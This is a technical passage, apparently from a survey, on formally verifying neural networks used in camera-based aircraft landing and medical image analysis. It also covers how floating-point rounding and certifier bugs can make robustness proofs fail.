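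*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) requires the intersection over union (IoU) to stay at or above 0.5 for every image in the perturbation set. Linear bound propagation first gives a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. The method then finds the lowest IoU within those ranges, using the fact that the IoU falls whenever a coordinate moves away from its true value. The worst box therefore has every coordinate at one end of its range, and a program can find it exactly. Simple interval arithmetic, by contrast, bounds the areas separately and ignores how they depend on each other.

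They tested a small detector with three convolutional layers on 40 synthetic images, each 256 × 256 pixels, from the runway-detection dataset LARD. The images showed Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway.

| Perturbation | Size | Proved with simple intervals | Proved with exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
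| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest perturbation in the table is a fifth of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to record. Some of the unproved cases may be false alarms.

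The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away. The same error lowers the IoU more for a small box. A sideways shift of 4 pixels lowers it to 0.76 for a box 30 pixels wide, but to 0.43 for one 10 pixels wide.

Even a high IoU may not be enough. In a common design, a second network receives only the part of the image inside the predicted box and locates the runway's corners, from which the system calculates the aircraft's position. A box that covers only the left nine-tenths of the runway has an IoU of 0.9 but cuts off the corners on the right. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that can enlarge boxes until they contain the runway at a chosen rate. This rate is guaranteed only on average, so the box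 for any particular image may still miss part of the runway.

The second network may also be the weaker part. Cohen and colleagues compared their detector results with those from an earlier check of a corner-finding network. The detector passed on all images with noise of up to 0.0002, while the corner finder passed on all images only with noise of up to 0.00000001. The researchers take the smaller figure as the limit for the whole system but call this way of combining the results naive. A perturbation can also move the box, which changes the picture the second network receives.

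Earlier checks of such networks treated each point separately. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) instead sets a joint limit on the errors of all the points, because the calculated position depends on them together. On pictures of a parked aircraft, this method proved robustness under strict error limits where separate checks failed.

### Moving the camera

A slight turn of the camera shifts objects in the image, unlike noise or a change in brightness. A pixel on the edge of a runway marking may then change from black to white, which is a far larger change than a useful noise limit allows.

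*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the perturbation set by the camera's movement. If the scene is flat, a formula called a homography maps each pixel of the new picture to its place in the original, so each pixel's value depends only on the movement. The method uses sampled movements to draw straight-line bounds around this relationship, then shifts the bounds outwards to allow for the fastest possible change in pixel value between samples. A verifier can use these bounds like any others.

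The method was applied to a network that reports whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. It proved the network's answer stable for only 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. The network had not been trained for robustness. Its answer may also be stable for some of the remaining images, because the bounds used in the proof include pictures that no camera movement would produce.

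The perturbation set now has physical units, so an engineer can compare it with camera vibration or misalignment. The flat-scene assumption fits a runway better than the buildings or hills around it. This assumption matters only when the camera changes position, because the formula for pure rotation is exact even for scenes with depth.

### Error rates in place of the network

The third substitute removes both the camera and the network from the analysis. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to Boeing's TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one situation with another. These are the counts for heading:

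| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers five ranges of distance from the centreline. At each step, the model picks an estimated position and heading at random according to these percentages, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees.

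When the aircraft is on the centreline but heading right, the network estimates its heading as left 10.7% of the time. It correctly identifies a central position 84.2% of the time. If both happen, the controller turns the aircraft further right, which the model counts as more than 35 degrees. The probability of this in one step is 0.107 × 0.842, or about 9%. Because the model has only three possible headings, it probably exaggerates the effect of a single wrong turn.

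Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that uses patterns in the network's last layers to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops if too many in a row are rejected. About 82% of the images passed. The share of correct headings was 76% among these, compared with 70% among all images, and the calculated risk of an accident fell with the check in place.

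PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, and the size of the network makes no difference to the calculation. The result depends instead on several assumptions about the data:

- The images are independent samples of what the camera will see in use, and those conditions do not change.
- Errors in position and heading are independent of each other.
- An error in one picture does not make the same error more likely in the next.

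The last assumption is doubtful, because a shadow that causes an error in one picture will often still be there in the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly corrects this by using separate error tables for bright and dark conditions and analysing 20 steps in each.

The percentages are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the accident risk, but could do so for only four steps within two hours of computation, and they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be about 0.14%.

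### Camera-based landing in 2026

Developers have tested camera-based landing systems in simulators and in flight. *LARD 2.0* (2026) concludes that landing by camera alone is technically feasible, but that most studies rely on private data or a single simulator. These studies also rarely detail the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should work. Without that description, an engineer cannot judge whether an image generator, a set of test images or an error table covers the right conditions.

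According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the case for trusting such a network often depends mainly on its results on images held back from training. The paper proposes examining the features the network computes internally, but notes that fully explaining a large network is infeasible.

The requirements for a runway detector are unsettled. Cohen and colleagues leave open how far from the runway the detector's bounding box must be stable and how high the IoU must be. The answers depend on how accurately the system must know the aircraft's position at each point of the approach, and on how much error in the box the later processing stages can tolerate.

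## Medical image classification and segmentation

Networks that read medical scans mainly classify or segment them. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "pneumonia" or "normal", while a segmentation network labels every pixel, for example to outline a kidney before radiotherapy. For both tasks, researchers mostly verify local robustness around existing scans, as they did for runway images. The value of a proof therefore depends on which changes to the scan it covers.

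### Why pixel noise says little about scanners

Independent pixel noise of up to ε is easy to verify because it is simply a separate range for each input.

Differences between scanners affect an image differently from worst-case noise. Suppose a network scores a chest X-ray by L − R, where L and R are the average brightness of the left and right lungs. Noise can brighten every pixel on the left by ε and darken every pixel on the right by ε, which raises the score by 2ε. A longer exposure adds roughly the same amount to both sides, so it barely changes the score. A scanner would therefore almost never produce the worst noise pattern.

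The noise limits within which verifiers can prove robustness are also small. A proof for noise of up to 1 of the 255 brightness steps does not cover an exposure change of 10 steps. Raising the limit to 10 would cover that change, but it would also admit unrealistic noise patterns, and the network would probably fail on some of them.

### Brightness shifts on small medical images

A brightness shift, as in the tests on Airbus's taxiing classifier, adds the same amount β to every pixel, so β is the only unknown in the verification. Clipping then sets each shifted value z to 0 if it is below 0 and to 1 if it is above 1. This equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so engineers can add it to the network as a layer.

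In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Aghdam of Vanderbilt University compare this perturbation with noise. They used chest X-rays with and without pneumonia and close-up pictures of skin lesions in seven classes. Both datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 nodes and a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights across the whole image.

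Marabou and α,β-CROWN each checked the same 20 correctly classified images in every setting, for 40 runs per setting. The noise limits were 1 and 3 steps for one dataset and 3 and 5 for the other. Each table cell gives the number of runs that proved robustness, then the number that found a counterexample. The remaining runs were undecided.

| Images and network | Noise, smaller limit | Noise, larger limit | Brightness, ±5 steps | Brightness, ±10 steps |
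|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, fully connected | 40 / 0 | 34 / 6 | 34 / 6 | 30 / 10 |
| X-ray, convolutional | 40 / 0 | 38 / 1 | 31 / 4 | 6 / 19 |
| Skin, fully connected | 38 / 2 | 34 / 6 | 33 / 7 | 26 / 13 |
| Skin, convolutional | 20 / 10 | 4 / 14 | 8 / 21 | 0 / 26 |

DiSanto and Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise, but the comparison is unfair because most of the brightness ranges were larger than the noise limits. When the range and the limit are equal, the allowed noise includes every allowed brightness shift, so noise must cause at least as many failures.

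The brightness results are still worrying. A shift of 10 steps is about 4% of the full range, and the X-ray networks were trained on images with random brightness changes of about that size. Even so, the convolutional network passed in only 6 of 40 runs.

With a limit of 120 seconds, Marabou left 71 of its 320 queries undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, 62 with a counterexample. Where β is the only unknown, a program could probably find most such counterexamples by running the network at a few hundred values of β, but ruling out violations between those values requires a verifier. The published totals include 145 counterexamples, but the comparison of the two verifiers adds up to 160 counterexamples.

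### The bias field

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the coil that picks up the signal is more sensitive to some parts of the body than to others, so the same tissue can look bright on one side of a scan and dark on the other. This distortion, called a bias field, multiplies the brightness at each position (u, v) by a factor b(u, v) that changes gradually across the image.

One way to describe such a field is a polynomial with powers from 0 to 3 in each direction:

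x′(u, v) = x(u, v) × b(u, v)

b(u, v) = the sum of c_ij uⁱ vʲ, for i and j from 0 to 3.

This has 16 coefficients. If c₀₀ is 1 and the others are 0, the image is unchanged. Because the original scan x is fixed, each new pixel value is a linear function of the coefficients. A fully connected layer can therefore compute the distorted image and pass it to the classifier. The combined network has 16 inputs, however many pixels the scan has, and ordinary verifiers can check it. Each scan needs its own layer because its pixel values become the layer's weights.

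*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) introduced this kind of encoding with a program called VeriNetBF. Because there are so few inputs, the program can also split their ranges, which would be infeasible for thousands of separate pixels. It analysed classifiers with up to 11 million weights and biases and 6.5 million ReLUs for three collections of images: CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles), ImageNet (larger photographs) and fastMRI (MRI scans from New York University).

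The verification competition later adopted a version of the task, but only with photographs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a bias-field benchmark that uses a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers. Each combined network has about 45,000 nodes and 363,000 weights and biases, and verifiers get five minutes per image. A good result on this benchmark is evidence that a verifier can handle bias fields, but not that any medical network is robust to them.

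The benchmark sets the perturbation size to ε = 0.06. In the polynomial above, with u and v running from 0 to 1, raising all 16 coefficients by 0.06 would nearly double the brightness in one corner. A radiologist could say whether a scan with that distortion is still usable, but probably not whether 0.06 is a sensible limit for a coefficient.

The encoding helps only if the verifier keeps track of the shared coefficients. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from a Vanderbilt research group, instead computes the darkest and brightest value that the field allows for each pixel and lets each pixel vary independently within that range. This set contains every permitted bias field, so a proof is still valid. It also contains checkerboards of dark and bright pixels, which no coil produces, so a proof can fail even if the network is robust to every permitted field. The tutorial treats gamma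 correction, a change in the contrast curve, the same way.

In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) also found that interval arithmetic often gave very loose bounds when they trained networks to withstand bias fields, because it does not account for the coefficients that neighbouring pixels share. Bounds that keep these coefficients as symbols gave up to 31% higher certified robustness and better accuracy.

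Bias fields also occur outside MRI. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe them as widespread in chest X-rays, where they result from poor image acquisition.

### A verdict for every pixel

Verifying a classifier's robustness involves checking that one label per image stays stable. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a 512 × 512 X-ray has 262,144 labels to verify. Checking each one separately would be far too slow, but reachability analysis can bound the outputs for all pixels in a single pass.

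The usual representation is the ImageStar, a star set whose centre and directions are whole images. For a brightness shift, ignoring clipping, the centre is the original scan and the only direction is an image with the value 1 everywhere. The bias field needs 16 directions. Independent noise needs one for every pixel, so it becomes computationally demanding on large scans.

Convolutions are linear, so an ImageStar passes through them exactly. At a ReLU, the verifier first computes the range of the incoming value. Suppose a pixel has the value −1 + α, where α, the weight of one direction, lies between −2 and 2. The pixel's value is then between −3 and 1. An exact method would split the set at 0. The approximate method replaces the output with a new variable β and three limits:

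β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α, β ≤ (α + 2)/4.

These limits describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph over this range. The triangle includes values that the network cannot produce, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

The verifier outputs a range for each label's score at each pixel. It reports a pixel as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label. If a different label meets this condition, the pixel's label has changed for every image in the set. If the ranges overlap, the result is unknown, either because the label can change or because the bounds are too loose.

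Researchers often sum up these verdicts as a robustness value, the percentage of pixels proved robust. This can hide serious failures because most of a scan is usually background. If a kidney fills 168 of 32,768 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), a network could fail on every kidney voxel and still score 99.5%.

Dividing by the size of the organ helps, but less so when there are many separate objects, such as the scattered brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. The standard accuracy measure for segmentation is the Sørensen–Dice index, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by their combined size. Carass, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating White Matter Lesion Segmentations with Refined Sørensen-Dice Analysis*, point out that the index is less informative when the number of objects is unknown. If a patient has one lesion of 900 voxels and five of 20 voxels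 each, a network that finds only the large one scores 2 × 900 / (900 + 1,000), or about 0.95, although it misses five of the six lesions.

Verifying each voxel can also give more useful results, such as bounds on a lesion's volume. If a verifier proves that the network always labels 900 voxels as lesion and leaves 60 undecided, the measured volume must lie between 900 and 960 voxels. A doctor tracking the lesion's growth could then judge whether that range is narrow enough.

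### Kidneys in CT scans

*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) verifies a network that outlines kidneys in computed tomography (CT) scans. The network is a U-Net, the standard design for medical segmentation. A U-Net shrinks the image to detect large features, then enlarges it, with connections that carry fine detail directly from the first half to the second. Stuart and Duggirala trained theirs on 30 cases and reduced the scans from 128 to 32 voxels in each direction, but the network still has about 460,000 ReLUs.

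They extended ImageStars to three dimensions and tested three kinds of change on three scans:

- Darkening: voxels above a brightness threshold become darker.
- Patch: a small block of voxels takes new values.
- Beam hardening: the centre of a slice becomes darker than its edges. This is a real fault of CT, because the body absorbs low-energy X-rays first.

For each, they measured fragility, the number of voxels whose label changes divided by the number of kidney voxels. Here are some of the results:

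| Change | Scan | Voxels with a changed label | Fragility | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening, 1 voxel | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Darkening, 50 voxels | 35 | 41 | 0.25 | 35 |
| Beam hardening, one slice | 35 | 18 | 0.11 | 18 |
| Beam hardening, one slice | 36 | 27 | 0.19 | 84 |
| Beam hardening, one slice | 37 | 25 | 0.33 | 15 |
| Patch 3 voxels wide | 36 | 39 | 0.28 | 159 |

In their summary, Stuart and Duggirala say that changing less than 3% of voxels alters up to 20% of the segmentation, although their detailed results reach 33%. The 33% represents only 25 voxels in a scan where the kidney has fewer than 80, and those 25 are less than 0.1% of the whole volume. Some of the changed labels were in slices that the perturbation had not touched.

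The paper describes darkening as a reduction by a factor of up to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015, but in its worked example a voxel with brightness 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is almost black. For beam hardening, the brightness at the centre of the slice falls by between 50 and 51 units. The set of perturbed scans therefore excludes the original scan and all milder distortions, and covers a range only one unit wide.

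This limits what the proofs add. The changed labels in the table are those that the verifier proved to differ from the original output for every image in the set, so running the network once on any of those images would have revealed them all. A verifier would be more useful for showing that labels stay the same over a wide range, but the wider range tested for beam hardening, from 50 to 150 units over several slices, exhausted 256 GB of memory on all three scans. Of the 38 tests, 31 finished, each taking between 44 minutes and almost a week.

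Stuart and Duggirala could not use α,β-CROWN, whose developers had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. They estimate that verifying scans of 512 voxels in each direction would require methods at least a thousand times more efficient.

### Lesions in MRI, and NNV3

Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) report that their Vanderbilt project on multiple sclerosis extended formal verification to lesion segmentation in three-dimensional MRI, with guarantees on worst-case performance under several transformations. Their poster, *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, describes this as the first formal verification of medical image segmentation, a claim that Stuart and Duggirala also make for their own later work. The poster doesn't give network sizes, run times or the share of voxels verified, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

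The same group develops NNV, the star-set verifier that also appears in the collision-avoidance tests. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which adds VolumeStar, an extension of ImageStars to videos and three-dimensional scans. VeriVITAL's tutorial shows how to apply it to a classifier of MRI or CT volumes.

The published tests of VolumeStar use ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits, not scans, with noise of up to 1, 2 or 3 brightness steps. NNV3 proved seven of the ten robust at each limit, in about 37 seconds on average, and left the other three undecided. Tumlin and colleagues state that more frames and larger images increase both memory use and run time, so these results give little indication of how the method would perform on a full MRI volume.

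NNV3 uses a second, probabilistic mode for medical segmentation. Tumlin and colleagues describe exact verification as infeasible for lung X-rays.

### Conformal reachability

The method behind this mode, conformal reachability, replaces a proof about every perturbed image with a statistical statement about randomly chosen ones. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, developed a version for large segmentation networks. It works in three steps:

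1. Draw up to 4,000 random images from the perturbation set, run the network on them and form the set of all weighted averages of the outputs.
2. Draw 8,000 more images and measure how far each output lies outside that set.
3. Enlarge the set by the second-largest of these distances.

At most one of the 8,000 outputs then lies outside the enlarged set. If more than 1 in 1,000 random images gave outputs outside this set, a sample of 8,000 would contain at most one such image only about 0.3% of the time. So, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random images from the perturbation set give outputs inside the enlarged set. The program can then use the enlarged set to determine a verdict for each pixel, as in ordinary reachability analysis.

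The 99.9% applies to all 262,144 pixels at once. If it applied to each pixel separately, about 262 of them could be wrong in a typical image.

| Scans | Image size | Weights and biases | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (outline of the lungs) | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 5.6 minutes |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 9.8 minutes |

Hashemi and colleagues tested 200 images of each kind. Some tests perturbed the whole image, while others darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, up to 15,726 in one X-ray. NNV's exact methods and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the same networks. Most of the probabilistic method's computation comes from running the network thousands of times, so the total depends little on the size of the perturbation.

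### How much weaker the guarantee is

A conformal guarantee does not limit the effect of up to 1 in 1,000 random perturbations, so one of these could remove a lesion from the segmentation. How serious this is depends on the number of unknowns.

When noise is independent across pixels, random images rarely come close to the worst case. If a score depends equally strongly on 10,000 pixels, positively on some and negatively on others, moving every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by 10,000ε. In random noise, most of the changes cancel, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 patterns change the score by more than 200ε. A conformal guarantee could therefore be correct and still miss a change 50 times as large as any in the sample. Someone who deliberately alters a scan could search for the pattern that produces such a change.

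The guarantee can miss far less when the distortion is a brightness shift. If β is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 steps, the 0.1% of values without a guarantee span only 0.02 of a step in total. The method is therefore much more convincing for distortions with one or a few parameters, which are also the ones with a clear clinical meaning. The tests on lungs and retinas, however, perturbed thousands of pixels separately.

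The guarantee also depends on how the samples are drawn. Hashemi and colleagues draw them uniformly, but a hospital's scanners may produce strong distortions far more often than uniform sampling does. They mention a more robust form of conformal inference as a possible remedy and leave it to future work.

Randomized smoothing makes a different compromise. It runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise added and gives each pixel the label that wins most often. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps with the old one and the vote can't change much. If a label wins with probability at least τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner stays the same for every change of total size up to

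r = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, r is about 0.17. Total size here means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

This guarantee covers every change within the radius, including deliberate ones. However, it applies only to the voting procedure, so a hospital that ran the original network once per scan would not have it. The program also estimates the probabilities from samples, which leaves a small chance of error. It gives no answer for pixels where no label reaches τ.

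| | Exact or bounded reachability | Randomized smoothing | Conformal reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network covered | the original | the vote over noisy copies | the original |
| Perturbations covered | all in the set | all within the radius | at least 99.9% of random ones |
| Chance that the sampling misleads | none | small, set by the user | small (0.3% in these tests) |

The radius of 0.17 is also small for medical purposes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, raising every pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray by one brightness step is a change of total size 512/255, or about 2, which is about 12 times the radius.

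Hashemi and colleagues compared the approaches on street scenes. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing left 7% of pixels without a guarantee, an improved version left 5%, and their simpler conformal method, which omits the set of weighted averages, left 0.06%. At a radius of 0.82, the figures were 39%, 28% and 0.08%. The conformal method leaves fewer pixels without a guarantee partly because its guarantee for each pixel is weaker, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ.

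### Counterexamples that an expert would also relabel

Every specification in this section assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. This is nearly always true for faint noise but may not be for larger and more realistic changes.

In the kidney study, darkening turns bright voxels almost black. If some of them belong to the kidney, the altered scan no longer shows tissue there, and a radiologist might leave them out of the outline too. A brightness shift can also clip a bright area of an X-ray to uniform white, which erases faint differences within it. In skin images, a lesion's darkness is one of the things a dermatologist considers.

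A counterexample of this kind shows a fault in the specification. If the expert keeps the original diagnosis, the fault is in the network. If the expert can no longer tell, neither label is clearly right, and it would make more sense to require the network to report low confidence or request another scan. DiSanto and Aghdam leave expert review of counterexamples to future work, so it is unclear how many of theirs a doctor would count as errors. The images are only 28 × 28 pixels, so a doctor might struggle to diagnose even the originals.

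Radiologists can practically review a perturbation range when the perturbation has few parameters. For brightness changes, engineers could show them the darkest and brightest version of each scan before verification and narrow the range until the radiologists' diagnosis no longer changes. A bias field with 16 coefficients has 65,536 combinations of extreme values, so engineers could show only a selection.

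Lesion edges are a further difficulty in segmentation, because two experts rarely draw exactly the same outline. A requirement that no edge pixel may change is therefore stricter than the standard experts meet themselves. Requiring that the lesion's measured volume stay within set limits, or that the network still find the lesion, would be closer to what doctors need.

### Stable and correct

The segmentation studies test robustness by comparing the network's output for perturbed scans with its output for the original scan, rather than with a doctor's outline. If the network misses a lesion in the original and in every perturbed version, the verifier reports those pixels as robust.

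Classification studies avoid part of this problem by checking only images that the network labels correctly, but their results leave out the network's errors. The fully connected X-ray network in the MedMNIST study labeled 83% of test images correctly. Within a brightness range of ±10 steps, its labels were proved stable in 30 of 40 runs. If the 20 images checked were typical, about 62% of all test images had labels that were both correct and provably stable.

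The skin networks were 69% and 71% accurate. About two-thirds of the images in that dataset show ordinary moles, so a network that classified every image as a mole would be nearly as accurate but would miss every melanoma. This failure would be visible in results for each disease but not in the overall share of robust images.

Accuracy can also fall when a network is used at another hospital. Stuart and Duggirala cite a pneumonia detector that may do much worse on X-rays from outside the hospital that supplied its training data, because equipment, image processing or diagnostic practice differs. A proof that the network is robust to brightness shifts in the first hospital's scans covers only a small part of that difference.

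Hospitals could check local robustness on each new patient's scan, since the check needs no correct label. The conformal method takes 5.6 minutes per X-ray, which is fast enough for many non-urgent cases, and the software could mark areas where the outline is unstable for a radiologist to inspect. It would not mark an outline that is stable but in the wrong place.

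## From the verified model to the running software

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a formula calculated with exact numbers. The software in an aircraft or hospital runs on a chip that rounds nearly every intermediate result. The verifier is also a program, so it may round numbers and have bugs too. A guarantee can therefore fail in use even if the specification and the mathematics behind the proof are correct.

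### How the order of additions changes an answer

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The problem is easier to see with three decimal digits. Suppose a node adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, and the system gives a warning if the total is above 100.5. The exact total is 100.8, so the system should give a warning.

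| Order | First sum | Stored as | Second sum | Stored as | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4 | 100 | 100.4 | 100 | no |
| (0.4 + 0.4) + 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 101 | yes |

Float32 behaves the same way with more digits. For example, it cannot store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. In most networks these rounding errors are tiny compared with the scores, so they can change a decision only when two scores are almost equal.

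The file that describes a network usually does not specify the order of additions. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the system processes at once. It can even vary between runs. Engineers can force a fixed order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows the computation and takes engineering effort.

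### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can produce false proofs by finding inputs that violated robustness claims from two verifiers. Verifiers still commonly assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume it both for the network and for their own calculations. Many of the proofs in earlier sections come from these tools.

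In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its calculations. The same network could label 98.11% of test images correctly on one system and 0.11% on another. None of the eight verifiers they tried detected every altered network. The researchers introduced these failures deliberately, so the failures matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

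### Bugs in a robustness certifier

A certifier is a small program that checks whether each output of a network is robust. Leino and colleagues published one with their networks that can answer "no decision". It relies on a number L, an upper limit on how fast the lead of the best score over another score can change per unit of input. An output is robust up to a distance ε if, for every other class,

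lead > L × ε.

If the lead is 0.6 and L is 1.5, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.4. If a bug makes the program calculate L as 0.1, it will certify the label up to a distance of 6.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in this code. One bug made L too small for some networks with small weights. Another made the program certify outputs whose scores were all equal, although such outputs lie on a boundary. Rounding could also reduce L to zero, so that every output passed. For one altered digit classifier, the program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found violations for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

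They then rewrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover that checks whether code does what the developer specified. The original program's estimate of L approached the true value from below, which is unsafe for an upper limit. The new program approaches it from above and calculates with exact fractions. In tests on three image collections, the share of images that were correctly classified and certified fell by at most 0.22 percentage points.

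The main drawback was the time needed to calculate L, which was 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a network that classifies small colour photographs. Each output then took only about 8 milliseconds to check. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which makes a small certifier a much more practical target than a large verifier.

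### Wrong answers in the competition

In the main track of the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: 55 from SobolBox, which relies on sampling, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. They also scored the results with a tolerance of 0.000001 on counterexamples, because some inputs violated a specification on one machine but not on another. This raised the count to 495, mostly because 433 "proved" answers now conflicted with an accepted counterexample.

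Many of those 433 answers may have been right. The earlier network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, satisfies the specification y ≤ 1. With a tolerance, however, the input x = 1 counts as a counterexample because its output is exactly 1.

Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules for 2026. The organisers now run every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot count against a verifier that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that, in the closest cases, the verdict still depends on how a particular program does the arithmetic.

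Some recorded errors are simply formatting problems. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because they wrote correct answers in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program required.

### Allowing for rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up. In three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 becomes the range [100, 101], and adding another 0.4 gives [100, 102]. This range contains the exact total and both computed totals. But it also contains the warning threshold of 100.5, so the verifier cannot determine whether the system will warn. PyRAT uses this kind of arithmetic.

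A verifier that rounds its bounds outward always covers the exact result, but its bounds may exclude the result the deployed software computes. Suppose both keep three significant digits. If the verifier calculates 100 − 100 + 0.4, it gets exactly 0.4 and has nothing to round. Software that calculates 100 + 0.4 − 100 gets 0, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 before subtracting. Szász and colleagues prove that range calculations are safe if they follow the software's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. They suspect that covering every possible order is computationally intractable in general.

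Murray instead adds an allowance E for the network's rounding errors:

lead > L × ε + E.

E has to cover the errors at every input within the distance ε of the image. To see whether this was necessary, Murray first searched for violations of the Dafny certifier's results in float32. For three ordinarily trained networks, the search found none at the usual distances, only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now found violations for 24, 204 and 370 certified images. The altered networks behave almost identically to the ordinary ones in exact arithmetic, so the Dafny certifier could not detect the change.

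The next table shows how much allowing for rounding lowers the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. ERAN, the verifier that includes DeepPoly, also has a mode that allows for rounding.

| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measured errors | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
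| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Small photographs | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |

For the "measured errors" column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers to measure the actual rounding errors at a given image. The comparison favours ERAN because ERAN checked smaller perturbation sets and left out some of the rounding.

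Neither method lost any certificates when the deployed network itself used 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers doubles the memory needed for the weights, which would matter little for networks as small as those for ACAS Xu. With 16-bit numbers, which save memory on small devices, neither method certified anything.

Murray's program takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image, and it calculates L for the photograph network in about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours. Murray developed the proofs of the theory with AI tools, but Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step. A person still has to confirm that the definitions and starting assumptions are right. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

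### Proofs that a small program can check

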